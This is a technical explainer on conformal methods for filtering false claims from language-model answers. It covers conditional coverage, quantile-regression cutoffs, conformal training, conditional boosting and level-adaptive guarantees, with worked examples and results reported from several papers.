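Two calibration responses are still too few to give a finite threshold, because any hypothetical score, however high, passes the check. The randomised version does return something about an obscure person, but one user may get a claim while another who asks the same question gets a blank answer.

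Without randomising, coverage in a group is at least 1−α and exceeds 1−α by at most |𝒢|/((n+1)P(X ∈ G)), where |𝒢| is the number of groups. With five groups and 5,890 calibration responses, the excess is at most 0.2 percentage points for a group that makes up 39.5% of prompts and at most 5.7 points for one that makes up 1.5%. Keeping this bound small therefore takes more calibration data when a group is small or there are many groups.

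The function class can also contain smooth functions. A nonnegative f in F describes a change in the mix of prompts, and coverage stays at 1−α under that change. For example, if page views are a feature, the guarantee still holds when users start asking about people in proportion to how often their Wikipedia pages are viewed. It does not hold if the model becomes less accurate about the same people, because it covers only changes in the mix of prompts.

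### Popular and obscure biographies

Cherian and colleagues tested this on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people sampled from Wikipedia. A language model labelled the claims using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The filter used the frequency score and allowed up to three false claims per biography. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 responses and tested on 2,500.

They divided the responses into five groups by how often each person's Wikipedia page was viewed in January 2023. The most popular group, with at least a million views, made up 8.7% of the data, and the least popular, with fewer than 100, made up 1.5%.

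With a single cutoff, coverage was substantially lower for biographies of people who were probably rare in the model's training data. That cutoff deleted claims about famous people unnecessarily and left too many errors in biographies of obscure people. The conditional cutoff kept more claims about frequently viewed people and fewer about rarely viewed ones, which brought coverage close to the target in all five groups.

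The function class in this experiment was the set of cubic polynomials in page views, not indicators for the five groups, so the theorem did not guarantee coverage within each group. The observed coverage was still accurate there, which suggests that a smooth curve with four coefficients can be enough when difficulty changes gradually with one feature. The evidence is weakest for the least popular group, which had only about 38 test responses per trial.

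### Moving the scores instead of the cutoff

A designer can get a prompt-dependent cutoff from the ordinary filter too. Subtract a function h(X) from the score of every claim in a response. The highest-scoring false claim falls by h(X) along with the rest, so the response's conformity score becomes S − h(X). If calibration then gives a single threshold t, the filter keeps a claim when

score − h(X) > t, which is the same as score > t + h(X).

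A single threshold on the shifted scores is therefore a prompt-dependent threshold on the original scores. As long as the designer fixes h without using the calibration labels, the shifted score is also a fixed claim score, so the marginal guarantee holds.

In the example with nine responses, suppose the designer had decided beforehand to subtract 0.30 from the score of every claim about an obscure person. The two high conformity scores become 0.55 and 0.60, and the eighth-smallest of the nine is now 0.60. Responses about well-known people then have a cutoff of 0.60 and keep three claims, while those about obscure people have a cutoff of 0.90 on the original scale and keep one. Without the subtraction, both would have kept one.

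Shifting the score guarantees only marginal coverage, and coverage within groups depends on how well h captures the differences between them. The conditional procedure guarantees coverage over F, however poor the scores are. If h belongs to F, shifting the scores before running that procedure changes nothing, because the regression adjusts g by exactly h and every claim is compared with the same cutoff. The shift can make a difference only if h is outside F, as a neural network's output usually would be.

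The ideal shift would remove all dependence on the prompt. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) proves that conditional coverage holds exactly when the conformity score is statistically independent of the features. It also uses this to explain the impossibility result, since a score that is independent of the features under every distribution must be constant and therefore useless. At a single error level α, it is enough for the score's 1−α quantile to be the same for every prompt.

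Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, estimate that quantile with a small neural network that takes an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their claim scores measure uncertainty, so the filter keeps claims that score below the cutoff. They divide each claim's uncertainty by the network's prediction for the prompt and calibrate one threshold for the ratios. If that threshold is 0.9, prompts with predictions of 0.50 and 0.25 get cutoffs of 0.45 and 0.225. Division is subtraction on a logarithmic scale, so the equivalence above still applies.

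The method has the same marginal guarantee as the ordinary filter, however inaccurate the network is, because the network's training data is separate from the calibration data. Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 responses in each of eight categories, such as books, cities and inventions, and had GPT-4o label the claims. They used 30% of the responses to train the network, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test, and repeated this for 100 random splits with a coverage target of 80%. They did not give the network the category labels.

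| Model | Category | Coverage, one cutoff | Coverage, adaptive | Claims removed, one cutoff | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

With the adaptive cutoff, coverage missed the target by an average of 0.9 percentage points across the eight categories for both models, compared with 3.6 points for Mistral and 6.5 for Gemma with a single cutoff. These figures average coverage over 100 splits before measuring the miss, but someone who deploys a filter calibrates it once. The adaptive method's coverage varied more from split to split. Combining the reported means and standard deviations gives a typical miss on a single split of 5.8 points for Mistral,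 slightly worse than the single cutoff's 5.3, and 5.9 points for Gemma, compared with 7.7. Part of this variation comes from the small test sets, which had about 90 responses per category under both methods. The adaptive cutoff clearly helped where categories differed a lot, but for Mistral the extra variation between splits cancelled the gain.

Total retention barely changed. The adaptive method kept 3.73 claims per prompt for Mistral and 4.82 for Gemma, while the single cutoff kept 3.66 for Mistral and 4.64 for Gemma. Rubashevskii and colleagues describe the effect as redistributing deletions across categories.

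They also ran Cherian and colleagues' method with category indicators and a trained claim score. Its coverage exceeded 80% in every category, by an average of 1.6 points for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma, and it removed more claims overall than the single cutoff. A cutoff without randomisation would produce coverage that is consistently too high, as it was here. With eight equal groups and 960 calibration responses, the bound allows an excess of up to 6.7 points. Because this method also changed the claim score, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cutoff.

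### The same regression for whole answers

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the conditional procedure to a different task. Its method, conditional factuality control (CFC), samples several complete answers to a question and returns a set of them that should contain at least one correct answer. A verifier scores each answer, with lower scores being better, and S is the lowest score among the correct answers. The method fits a cutoff for S by quantile regression with the test point added, and keeps every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

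The guarantee is that coverage is at least 1−α under any reweighting of the questions by a nonnegative function in F. A second version, CFC-PAC, lowers α slightly so that, with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting cutoff has coverage of at least 1−α for the original α. This second guarantee applies to average coverage over questions, not coverage within groups. It also relies on a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Cherian and colleagues' general theorem shows that a penalty can move coverage away from the target, and the margin Ye and colleagues subtract from α has no separate term for that shift.

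Ye and colleagues do not report claim retention because their method keeps or drops whole answers. The closest equivalent is the number of answers in the returned set, where fewer is better. With an 80% coverage target on TriviaQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, a single cutoff returned 1.43 answers on average and covered 65.1% of the harder group of questions. CFC-PAC raised coverage of that group to 76.3% but returned 1.72 answers on average. A version of CFC that cuts the set off after its best answer returned an average of 1.21, but its overall coverage fell to 76.2%. The theorem does not apply to this shortened set, only to the full one.

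On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 95% target, the single cutoff returned an average of 4.73 of five sampled answers and covered 79.9% of the worst-served group. CFC-PAC returned 4.59 and covered 88.8%, and the shortened CFC returned 2.35 and covered 88.5%. But a baseline that always returned one answer covered 96.4% overall and 86.5% of the worst-served group. The conditional methods covered about two percentage points more of that group than the baseline did, but they returned more than twice as many answers.

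Ye and colleagues also prove that an ideal conditional cutoff returns no more answers on average than a single cutoff, under assumptions about how scores change with difficulty. There is no such general result for claims. In the earlier example with one reliable and one doubtful half of responses, the filter that kept more claims removed every claim from the doubtful half and allowed extra errors in the reliable half. Requiring coverage in both halves would rule out that filter, so a conditional guarantee can reduce the total number of claims kept, even with a perfect score.

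### The order of claims within a response

A prompt-dependent cutoff applies equally to every claim in a response, so it can change how many claims are kept, but it always keeps the ones with the highest scores. Suppose a response has true claims scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 and a false claim scored 0.90. A cutoff of 0.90 keeps one true claim. Any lower cutoff also keeps the false claim, so even someone who knew all the labels could not keep the other two true claims without it. If a better scoring function gave the false claim 0.60, a cutoff of 0.60 would keep only the three true claims.

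If no false claim may survive, a cutoff can keep at most the true claims that score above the highest-scoring false one. Adding features to the function class can bring the filter closer to that limit but cannot raise it. Subtracting h(X) from the scores or dividing them by a positive number doesn't raise it either, because both leave the order of claims within the response unchanged.

Rubashevskii and colleagues' results fit this account. The adaptive cutoff removed 82.0% of true claims for Mistral and 80.7% for Gemma, compared with 82.2% and 81.3% for the single cutoff. Even calibrating separately for each category, using the correct labels, removed 84.1% of all claims for Mistral, averaged over categories, compared with 84.4% for the single cutoff. The claim score was weak at picking out false claims. For Mistral, it reached 0.36 on a measure where a perfect score gets 1 and random scores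 reached 0.19.

An adjustment can change the order of the claims only if it depends on the claim as well as the prompt, which makes it a new claim score. Cherian and colleagues train such a score by differentiating through the conditional procedure.

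## How can a score be trained when the threshold moves with it?

Cherian and colleagues call their training method conditional boosting. It adjusts a claim score so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible after calibration. Write p_θ for a score with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights on several base signals (the raw sources of evidence about a claim). The method looks for

θ* = argmax_θ Σ_i Σ_j 1{p_θ(P_i, C_ij) ≥ τ̂_i(θ)},

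where C_ij is the j-th claim in the response to prompt P_i, and τ̂_i(θ) is the threshold for that response. The double sum counts the surviving claims in responses that were not used to calibrate the threshold.

The usual way to solve such a problem is gradient ascent, which calculates how the count would change if θ changed slightly, then moves θ in the direction that increases the count. This is difficult here for two reasons. First, the count is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves every claim on the same side of the threshold. Second, θ also affects the count through the threshold, which depends on the scores of the false claims in the calibration responses. The threshold comes from a regression, so it isn't obvious how to differentiate it.

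Holding the threshold fixed during training doesn't work. Adding 1 to every claim's score would increase the number of claims kept during training, but calibration would then raise the threshold by 1, and the filter would keep the same claims as before. Training the score to predict the labels avoids this problem, but it optimizes accuracy on all claims, not specifically on the few high-scoring false claims that set the threshold.

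### Conformal training

*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) presents conformal training (ConfTr), a method for training image classifiers through a moving threshold. The classifier returns a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one with probability 1−α and otherwise be as small as possible. The set includes each label whose estimated probability reaches a threshold chosen by calibration.

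ConfTr simulates the whole procedure at every training step. It takes a small batch of labelled images, splits it at random into two halves, computes a threshold from one half and builds label sets for the other. The loss is the average size of those sets, and its gradient is used to update the classifier. After training, the designer discards the thresholds computed along the way and calibrates as usual on labelled data not used in training. The guarantee comes from this final calibration, so approximations during training cannot invalidate it.

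Two approximations make the rehearsal differentiable. ConfTr replaces each yes-or-no decision about a label with a sigmoid, σ((score − threshold)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score passes the threshold, and a smaller temperature T makes the rise steeper. ConfTr also computes the threshold, which is a quantile of the scores, with a smoothed form of sorting, so that it changes gradually with the scores.

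Stutz and colleagues compared ConfTr with ordinary training, which uses the cross-entropy loss to reward high probabilities for the right labels, and with a method by Anthony Bellotti that keeps the threshold fixed. They also tested ConfTr with an added loss term that rewards including the right label in the set. The table gives the average number of labels per set at α = 0.01.

| Data set | Cross-entropy | Fixed threshold | ConfTr | ConfTr with added term |
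|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, with 100 classes) | 10.63 | 10.91 | 10.78 | 10.44 |

The fixed threshold made the prediction sets larger on three of the five data sets. ConfTr gave smaller sets than the fixed threshold on all five, which supports the case for including calibration in training. Its gain over cross-entropy is less consistent, ranging from about 2% to 19% with the added term. Without that term, ConfTr made no difference on EMNIST and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. When Stutz and colleagues trained from scratch, ConfTr could lower accuracy by 2% to 6% and still give smaller sets, so the most accurate classifier does not always work best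 after calibration.

The batches also have to be large enough for the error level. On MNIST, training failed to converge with batches of 100, which left 50 images for each practice calibration. At α = 0.01, a finite threshold needs at least 99 calibration examples. A claim filter at α = 0.1 needs only nine, but a threshold that depends on several features needs more.

### Differentiating a conditional threshold

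Cherian and colleagues keep the sigmoid and the repeated random splits, but they get their threshold from the quantile regression used for the conditional guarantee. That regression fits a weighted sum of d features, Φ(X)ᵀβ, to the conformity scores, and they found that its threshold has an exact derivative.

The pinball loss is made of straight lines, so minimising it is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Such a problem has a solution at a corner of the region the constraints allow. In a quantile regression, a corner is a fit that passes exactly through d of the conformity scores, just as a line with a slope and an intercept can pass exactly through two points. The d scores that the optimal fit passes through form the optimal basis, B.

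Once B is known, the rest is algebra. Let Φ_B be the d-by-d matrix of the basis responses' features and S_B(θ) the list of their conformity scores. The fit passes through these points, so β = Φ_B⁻¹ S_B(θ), and the threshold for a held-out response with features Φ(X_i) is

τ̂_i(θ) = Φ(X_i)ᵀ Φ_B⁻¹ S_B(θ).

The features don't depend on θ, so the derivative is

∂τ̂_i/∂θ = Φ(X_i)ᵀ Φ_B⁻¹ ∂S_B/∂θ.

The conditional procedure includes the held-out response in the fit, with a hypothetical conformity score S, and the proof has to account for this. For every S above the threshold, the held-out point lies above the fitted surface. The pinball loss has the same slope however far above the surface the point lies, so the fit is the same for all such S. A small enough change in θ also leaves every non-basis point on the same side of the surface, so B stays the same. Near the current θ, the threshold is therefore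 the height at X_i of the surface determined by B, which is a linear function of the d basis scores.

Each conformity score depends on a single false claim, so ∂S_B/∂θ depends only on how the scores of d false claims change with θ, one claim from each basis response. The other responses in the calibration half affect the derivative only by helping to determine which d responses form the basis.

The result requires the threshold to be finite and the regression to have a unique, non-degenerate solution, meaning a single best fit that passes through exactly d points. Cherian and colleagues say that this nearly always holds. It fails in the earlier example with nine calibration responses and α = 0.2 if the only feature is an intercept. With the held-out response added at the top, there are ten scores, and every cutoff between the eighth and the ninth gives the same loss, because raising the cutoff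 lowers the loss by 0.8 per unit for each of the two scores above it and raises the loss by 0.2 per unit for each of the eight below. Cherian and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores or the features. In this example only noise in the features would help, because the tie depends on how many scores lie on each side of the cutoff.

The formula also requires a threshold that is linear in the features and a regression with no penalty on large coefficients. Noh and colleagues say conditional boosting keeps more true claims, but object that a linear threshold function is too simple to capture groups of responses that differ in meaning. The features themselves can be as complicated as necessary, as long as they don't depend on θ, but each extra feature adds a response to the basis and makes the threshold harder to estimate.

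### One gradient step

Suppose the function class contains only an intercept, so that every response has the same threshold and the basis is a single response. There are nine calibration responses and α is 0.25, which puts the threshold at the eighth-smallest conformity score. The claim score mixes two signals, a and b:

p_θ = θa + (1−θ)b.

Training starts at θ = 0.5. The highest-scoring false claim in the basis response has a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so the threshold is 0.60 and rises by 0.6 per unit increase in θ. A claim in a held-out response has a = 0.5 and b = 0.7. It also scores 0.60, but its score falls by 0.2 per unit increase in θ. Its margin, the score minus the threshold, therefore changes by −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 per unit, so training should lower θ.

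At a margin of zero and a temperature of 0.1, the sigmoid's slope is 2.5, so the gradient is 2.5 × (−0.8) = −2. With a step size of 0.05, θ drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The false claim now scores 0.54 and the held-out claim scores 0.62. If the false claim still sets the threshold, the margin has grown from 0 to 0.08.

Another held-out claim, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, shows why the threshold's derivative matters. The claim's score rises by 0.2 per unit of θ, so a method that treated the threshold as fixed would raise θ to increase the claim's margin. But the threshold rises three times as fast as the score, so the margin grows only if θ falls.

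A derivative is only reliable near the current θ. Suppose the response with the seventh-smallest conformity score has a top false claim with a = 0.4 and b = 0.7. At θ = 0.5 this claim scores 0.55 and doesn't affect the threshold. Its score rises as θ falls, and at θ = 0.444 it overtakes the false claim that had been setting the threshold. By θ = 0.4 it scores 0.58 and sets the threshold itself, so the first held-out claim has a margin of 0.04 instead of 0.08. The threshold now falls as θ rises, so the gradient for the held-out claim points back towards 0.444. Because of such changes, training has to find the basis again after every step.

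The sigmoid can also reward changes to the score that don't keep any more claims. Suppose five claims all score 0.2 below the threshold. At a temperature of 0.1, each contributes 0.12 to the smooth count, for a total of 0.60. If training halves all the weights in the score, every margin halves too and the total rises to 1.34, but the real filter still deletes all five claims. With all the weights at zero, the smooth count would equal half the number of claims, which is more than most filters keep at strict error levels. The mixture above avoids this by making its two weights sum to one, and a low temperature weakens the effect.

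### The algorithm and its shortcut

Each round of Cherian and colleagues' algorithm starts by splitting the training responses at random into two parts. For each response in the second part, it finds the optimal basis from the first part plus that response, and computes the threshold. It then sums the sigmoid of (threshold − score) over all the claims to get a smooth approximation to the number of deleted claims. Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that averages gradients over recent steps, updates θ to reduce that sum.

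Finding a separate basis for every held-out response is slow, and the computation in each step grows with the square of the number of responses. In their experiments, Cherian and colleagues instead fitted the quantile regression once per round, to the first part alone, and used the same coefficients for every response in the second part. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

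The shortcut can't weaken the guarantee, because the final calibration uses the full conditional procedure on separate data. But it can change the gradient. In the example with nine responses and α = 0.25, leaving out the held-out response moves the threshold from the eighth-smallest conformity score to the seventh. The seventh score belongs to the false claim with a = 0.4 and b = 0.7, so the derivative of the threshold is −0.3 instead of 0.6, and θ should now rise for the first held-out claim. With 705 responses and α = 0.1, the shortcut uses the 635th-smallest score instead of the 636th. The two thresholds would be almost identical, but their derivatives could still move θ in opposite directions.

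### A gradient from very few responses

Noorani, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction*, trace ConfTr's unstable training to this dependence on single cases. They show that the true derivative of a quantile is the average rate at which scores change with θ, taken over all cases whose score equals the quantile. ConfTr in effect uses one such case. Larger batches make the threshold more accurate, but the derivative still comes from a single case, so its variance doesn't shrink to zero as the batch grows.

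Their remedy, VR-ConfTr, averages the derivatives of the m cases with scores closest to the threshold. In the worked example with m = 2, the two false claims closest to the threshold have derivatives of 0.6 and −0.3, which average 0.15. The first held-out claim's margin then changes by −0.35 per unit of θ, and the same step size moves θ to 0.456, just short of where the two false claims' scores cross. The average is slightly biased because it includes cases that aren't exactly at the threshold. A larger m increases this bias but reduces the noise.

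On MNIST, VR-ConfTr's sets contained 3.69 labels on average, compared with 3.99 for ConfTr and 4.12 for cross-entropy training, and its results varied about half as much between runs as ConfTr's. On abdominal scans, ConfTr's sets contained 6.36 labels on average, far worse than the 4.82 from cross-entropy training. VR-ConfTr's averaging clearly fixed this, bringing the size down to 4.78, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.18, so the result is no evidence that conformal training improves on cross-entropy.

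Conditional boosting has the same weakness, since each threshold's derivative comes from d false claims. For medical questions, Cherian and colleagues' threshold had about nine coefficients, so its derivative depended on about nine false claims at each step. Drawing a new split at each step and letting Adam average over recent steps should smooth out much of the noise over 1,000 steps. Noorani and colleagues designed their averaging for a single threshold and tested it only on image classifiers. Adapting it to a conditional threshold would mean averaging over responses close to the fitted surface.

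### Why train with the conditional threshold?

A designer could train a score with ConfTr's simpler, marginal threshold and switch to the conditional procedure for the final calibration. The guarantee would still hold, but the score would have been trained for a different filter. Cherian and colleagues also argue that training with a marginal threshold optimizes the score for the wrong goal, and they built an artificial regression problem to show this.

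In this problem, each case has two features, and the outcome is random noise whose variance is the sixth power of the first feature. That feature ranges from 1 to 10, so the standard deviation of the noise ranges from 1 to 1,000. The method must return an interval that contains the outcome. The score is the absolute value of the outcome divided by |Xᵀθ|, so θ controls how the interval's width changes with the features. Cherian and colleagues trained θ for 500 steps on 1,000 cases, once with ConfTr and once with conditional boosting, and evaluated both on 2,000 new cases.

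ConfTr sometimes gave shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the variance was high. Conditional boosting had nearly perfect coverage across the whole range. Under a marginal guarantee, training can shorten the average interval by missing the outcomes that need the widest intervals and making up the lost coverage on cases where the interval only has to widen slightly.

The same problem could arise with claim scores that depend on the topic. Under a marginal threshold, training could raise the scores of all claims on topics with long responses, even though this would cause errors. The synthetic experiment doesn't involve claims and uses an extreme spread of noise, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it would be in a real filter.

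### Results on medical questions

Cherian and colleagues ran their main test on medical questions from MedLFQA, a collection with reference answers. GPT-4o split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. The trained score was a weighted sum of four signals: the frequency score, the model's stated confidence in the claim, the claim's position in the response, and the probability the model gave to "true" as a one-letter verdict. They trained the weights for 1,000 steps, then calibrated and tested the filter on 100 random splits of the remaining data.

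At α = 0.1, the filter kept 39% of all claims on average, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone. That is over 60% more claims at the same error level, and retention rose on every data set in the collection.

However, the trained score differs from the baseline in both its three extra signals and its learned weights, so part of the gain might come from the extra signals even without training. Separating the two effects would require results on the same splits for the frequency score, an untrained mixture of all four signals, and the trained mixture.

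Cherian and colleagues provide half of this in an ablation, an experiment that adds the parts of the method one at a time. They start from an equal-weight mixture of the signals and report that learning the weights by boosting substantially improved retention at the fixed level of 90%. But they show this result in a chart without stating the numbers, and the experiment used slightly different features for the threshold, so it can't be used to divide up the 15 points.

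The equal-weight mixture also doesn't have to fall between 24% and 39%. The frequency score runs from −1 to 1 and the two probabilities run from 0 to 1, so equal weights don't give the signals equal influence. A weak signal with a wide range could make the mixture worse than the frequency score alone. Learned weights would then gain more than 15 points over the mixture, but part of that gain would come from correcting a poor starting point.

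The labels also call for caution, because the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the reference answer supports each claim. If it labels a high-scoring true claim as unsupported, that claim can enter the basis, and training will then lower the scores of similar true claims. The experiment uses the same labels to measure retention and coverage, so it can't detect the mistake.

### What the objective rewards

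The objective counts every claim the filter keeps, whether true or false. Training can therefore use the error allowance on a few long answers, where each extra false claim adds as much to the objective as a true one. The same can happen with any filter that only maximises retention.

Suppose two scores both reach 90% coverage on 100 responses, meaning that each keeps no false claims in 90 of them. Score A keeps three true claims in each of those 90 responses, and eight true claims and 12 false ones in each of the other ten. Score B keeps four true claims in every response, plus one false claim in each of the other ten.

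| | Claims kept | True claims kept | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 470 | 350 | 120 |
| Score B | 410 | 400 | 10 |

Training would choose score A, although nearly every user would be better off with score B. The objective also adds up claims instead of averaging the share kept in each response, so a response with 30 claims has as much influence as three responses with 10 claims each.

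Counting only true claims would favour score B, and it needs no extra labels because every training response is already labelled. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) train with such a loss in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* and describe it as the one Cherian and colleagues use, but the published objective of conditional boosting counts all retained claims. The 39% figure is likewise a share of all claims, so it may include some false ones. At 90% coverage, those false claims would be concentrated in about a tenth of the responses.

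### Results on biographies

Cherian and colleagues also trained a score for their Wikipedia biographies. This time they left out the frequency score because of the computation it requires and combined only the three less demanding signals. They compared the trained weights with equal weights on the same three signals, so any difference comes from the weights alone. At α = 0.1, the trained weights kept more claims, though the gain is again shown only in a chart. The comparison does not show whether training would help a filter that already uses the frequency score, which performed better than the other signals on this task.

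The filter could again leave up to three false claims in each biography, so the gradient follows the score of the fourth-highest-scoring false claim. Cherian and colleagues allowed these errors because the signals tracked the truth less closely than for the medical questions, and guaranteeing no false claims would have deleted too much.

This allowance is a problem because the objective counts false claims as well as true ones. Training can raise the scores of a biography's top three false claims and count them as retained without affecting its conformity score. In a biography with 20 claims, three of them false, a score could keep all 20 and count as a complete success. Some of the extra claims that training recovered may therefore be false claims that the criterion permits. Reporting true and false claims separately would show how many of them are false.

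### Training the threshold instead

Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, leave the score alone and train the threshold. They look for a function h(x) that makes prediction sets as small as possible on average while meeting a conditional guarantee over a class of functions F. Their method turns this into a contest between two functions with the objective

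g(f, h) = E[f(X) · (1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1−α))] − E[size of the set],

where S is the conformity score of the right answer. One player chooses h to maximise g, which favours small sets, and the other chooses f from F to minimise it, which penalises any reweighting of the data under which h misses its coverage target. The algorithm alternates between a few gradient steps for each player, with a smoothed version of the indicator. Because h is a free function here and not the output of a calibration step, there is no hidden dependence to differentiate.

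Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a rich enough set of functions h, this contest leads to the smallest sets that satisfy the guarantee for the given score. With finite data, coverage holds only up to an error term that depends on how complex h is. Conditional boosting avoids this error term because it calibrates again after training.

Cherian and colleagues describe the contest as another approach to their own problem, but a trained score can change the order of claims within a response, while h(x), like any prompt-dependent threshold, would leave it unchanged. The two methods can be combined, and Kiyani and colleagues report that applying theirs to a classifier trained with ConfTr made its sets even smaller.

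*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) takes an intermediate approach for multiple-choice questions. It trains a small neural network to score the answer options from a language model's internal activations, and fits the threshold as another parameter at the same time. Neither determines the other during training, so the method avoids differentiating through a quantile. It then discards the fitted threshold and computes a new one on separate calibration data.

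## When is it better to promise less and keep more?

Training the claim score raised the share of claims kept on Cherian and colleagues' medical questions from 24% to 39%, but the filter still deleted most claims to reach 90% coverage. When no available score separates a response's true claims from its false ones, the designer can keep more of the answer only by weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues' level-adaptive method sets the guarantee's level separately for each prompt and shows the user that level.

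In their example, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked, "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" It replied that the vaccine is typically for adults 50 and older, takes two doses two to six months apart, and is currently needed once in a lifetime, and that it is best to consult a healthcare provider. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed nearly all of this answer at a fixed level of 90%, while the level-adaptive method kept nearly all of it with a stated level of 63%.

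The 63% applies to the answer as a whole. If an answer had ten independent and equally reliable claims, a level of 63% would mean each was true with probability 0.955, compared with 0.990 at a level of 90%. Each claim would still be fairly safe to rely on, but the user would have no way of knowing which one to doubt.

The example overstates the effect of lowering the level, because the two filters also used different scores. The 90% filter used the frequency score, and the 63% filter used a score trained by conditional boosting, which might have kept more of the answer at 90% too.

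### A separate error level for each prompt

The method replaces the constant α with a level function α(X), which gives the permitted error probability for a response with features X. The quantile regression behind the conditional guarantee then uses a different pinball loss for each response. With r = S_i − g(X_i), the gap between a response's conformity score and the fitted cutoff, the loss is

(1 − α(X_i)) · r if r is positive, and α(X_i) · |r| if r is negative.

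At α(X_i) = 0.4, a conformity score above the cutoff costs only 1.5 times as much as one the same distance below it, compared with nine times at 0.1, so responses with a lenient level push the cutoff up less. The rest of the procedure is almost unchanged. The random draw U for the new response now lies between −α(X) and 1−α(X), and the earlier proof goes through with α(X) in place of α. The result is Cherian and colleagues' Theorem 3.2:

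E[f(X) · (1{no retained claim is false} − (1 − α(X)))] = 0 for every f in F.

To see what this promises a user, let f equal 1 when α(X) lies in an interval I and the prompt belongs to a group G, and 0 otherwise. If F contains that function, dividing by the probability of the event gives

P(no retained claim is false | α(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G) = E[1 − α(X) | α(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G].

Of the answers with stated levels between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. Forecasters call such probabilities calibrated. When they predict a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. If the groups are medical topics, the stated levels are accurate within each topic.

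Multicalibration, a similar property studied in computer science, concerns how accurate probabilities are given one particular calibration set. Theorem 3.2, like the guarantees for a fixed α, averages over possible calibration sets, so an unusual set can make the stated levels consistently a little too high or too low.

### When the stated level means nothing

The theorem holds for any function class F, but it guarantees very little if F is poorly chosen. If F contains only constants, the theorem guarantees only that average coverage equals the average stated level, and individual levels can be very wrong.

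Cherian and colleagues showed this with simulated data. They drew X and Y independently from standard normal distributions, used Y as the conformity score, and set α(X) to the sigmoid of X. In each of 500 trials, they calibrated on 1,000 cases and tested on one more. When F contained only constants, true coverage was unrelated to the stated level.

A constant class gives every case the same cutoff, and Y doesn't depend on X, so every case has the same chance of being covered. By the theorem, that chance must equal the average stated level, which is 50%. The stated level is 88% for a case with X = −2 and 12% for a case with X = 2, but the actual chance is 50% for both.

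Adding α(X) to the class as a second feature largely fixed the problem. It let the cutoff fall as the permitted error rose, and the stated levels came close to the true ones. The ideal cutoff follows the curved quantile function of the normal distribution, so a straight line in α(X) can't match it exactly but approximates it well away from the extremes.

For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues added an indicator for each 0.05-wide interval of α(X). They warn that a large class slows the computation and can reduce retention. It also leaves less data for each interval. If the 2,354 calibration responses were spread evenly over seven intervals, each would have about 336, and the true coverage of answers labelled 65% would vary by roughly 2.6 percentage points from one calibration set to another. For the biographies, they added one term, (α(X) − 0.1)², to the polynomial in page views.

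### Finding a level that keeps 70% of claims

The designer still has to choose α(X). Cherian and colleagues wanted the smallest error level that would let them keep at least 70% of a response's claims, and they estimated it from data they did not use for the final calibration.

They divided 1,421 medical responses into two parts. On the first 720, they ran the ordinary conditional procedure at 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. For each response in the second part, they recorded the share of claims kept at each value and found α*, the smallest α for which the response kept at least 70% of its claims at that value and at all larger ones. The condition on larger values is needed because the regressions for different levels are fitted separately and their cutoffs can cross, so a response might keep 70% of its claims at one value of α and fewer at the next.

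They then used a 0.85-quantile regression to predict α* from features of the prompt and response. This aims for an α high enough that about 85% of similar responses keep 70% of their claims. Finally, they limited α(X) to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the stated level is always between 50% and 90%.

This procedure gives most responses a weaker guarantee than necessary. Suppose the values of α* for a group of similar responses are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.50. The 0.85 quantile is 0.44, so all of them get a stated level of 56%, although half could have kept 70% of their claims at a level of 70% or higher. Predicting the median instead would raise the stated level to 70%, but half of the responses would then miss the retention target.

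An inaccurate estimate of α(X) doesn't make the stated levels wrong, because the theorem holds for any level function chosen before the final calibration. It can only cause the method to keep too many or too few claims. The 70% target isn't guaranteed, and some difficult responses will miss it because α(X) has an upper limit.

### What the lower levels bought

On the medical questions, the stated levels ranged from about 50% to 85%. Across 100 random splits, the share of answers without false claims closely matched the stated level in each interval. In every data set in the collection, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. With a fixed level of 90%, the same trained score kept an average of 39%.

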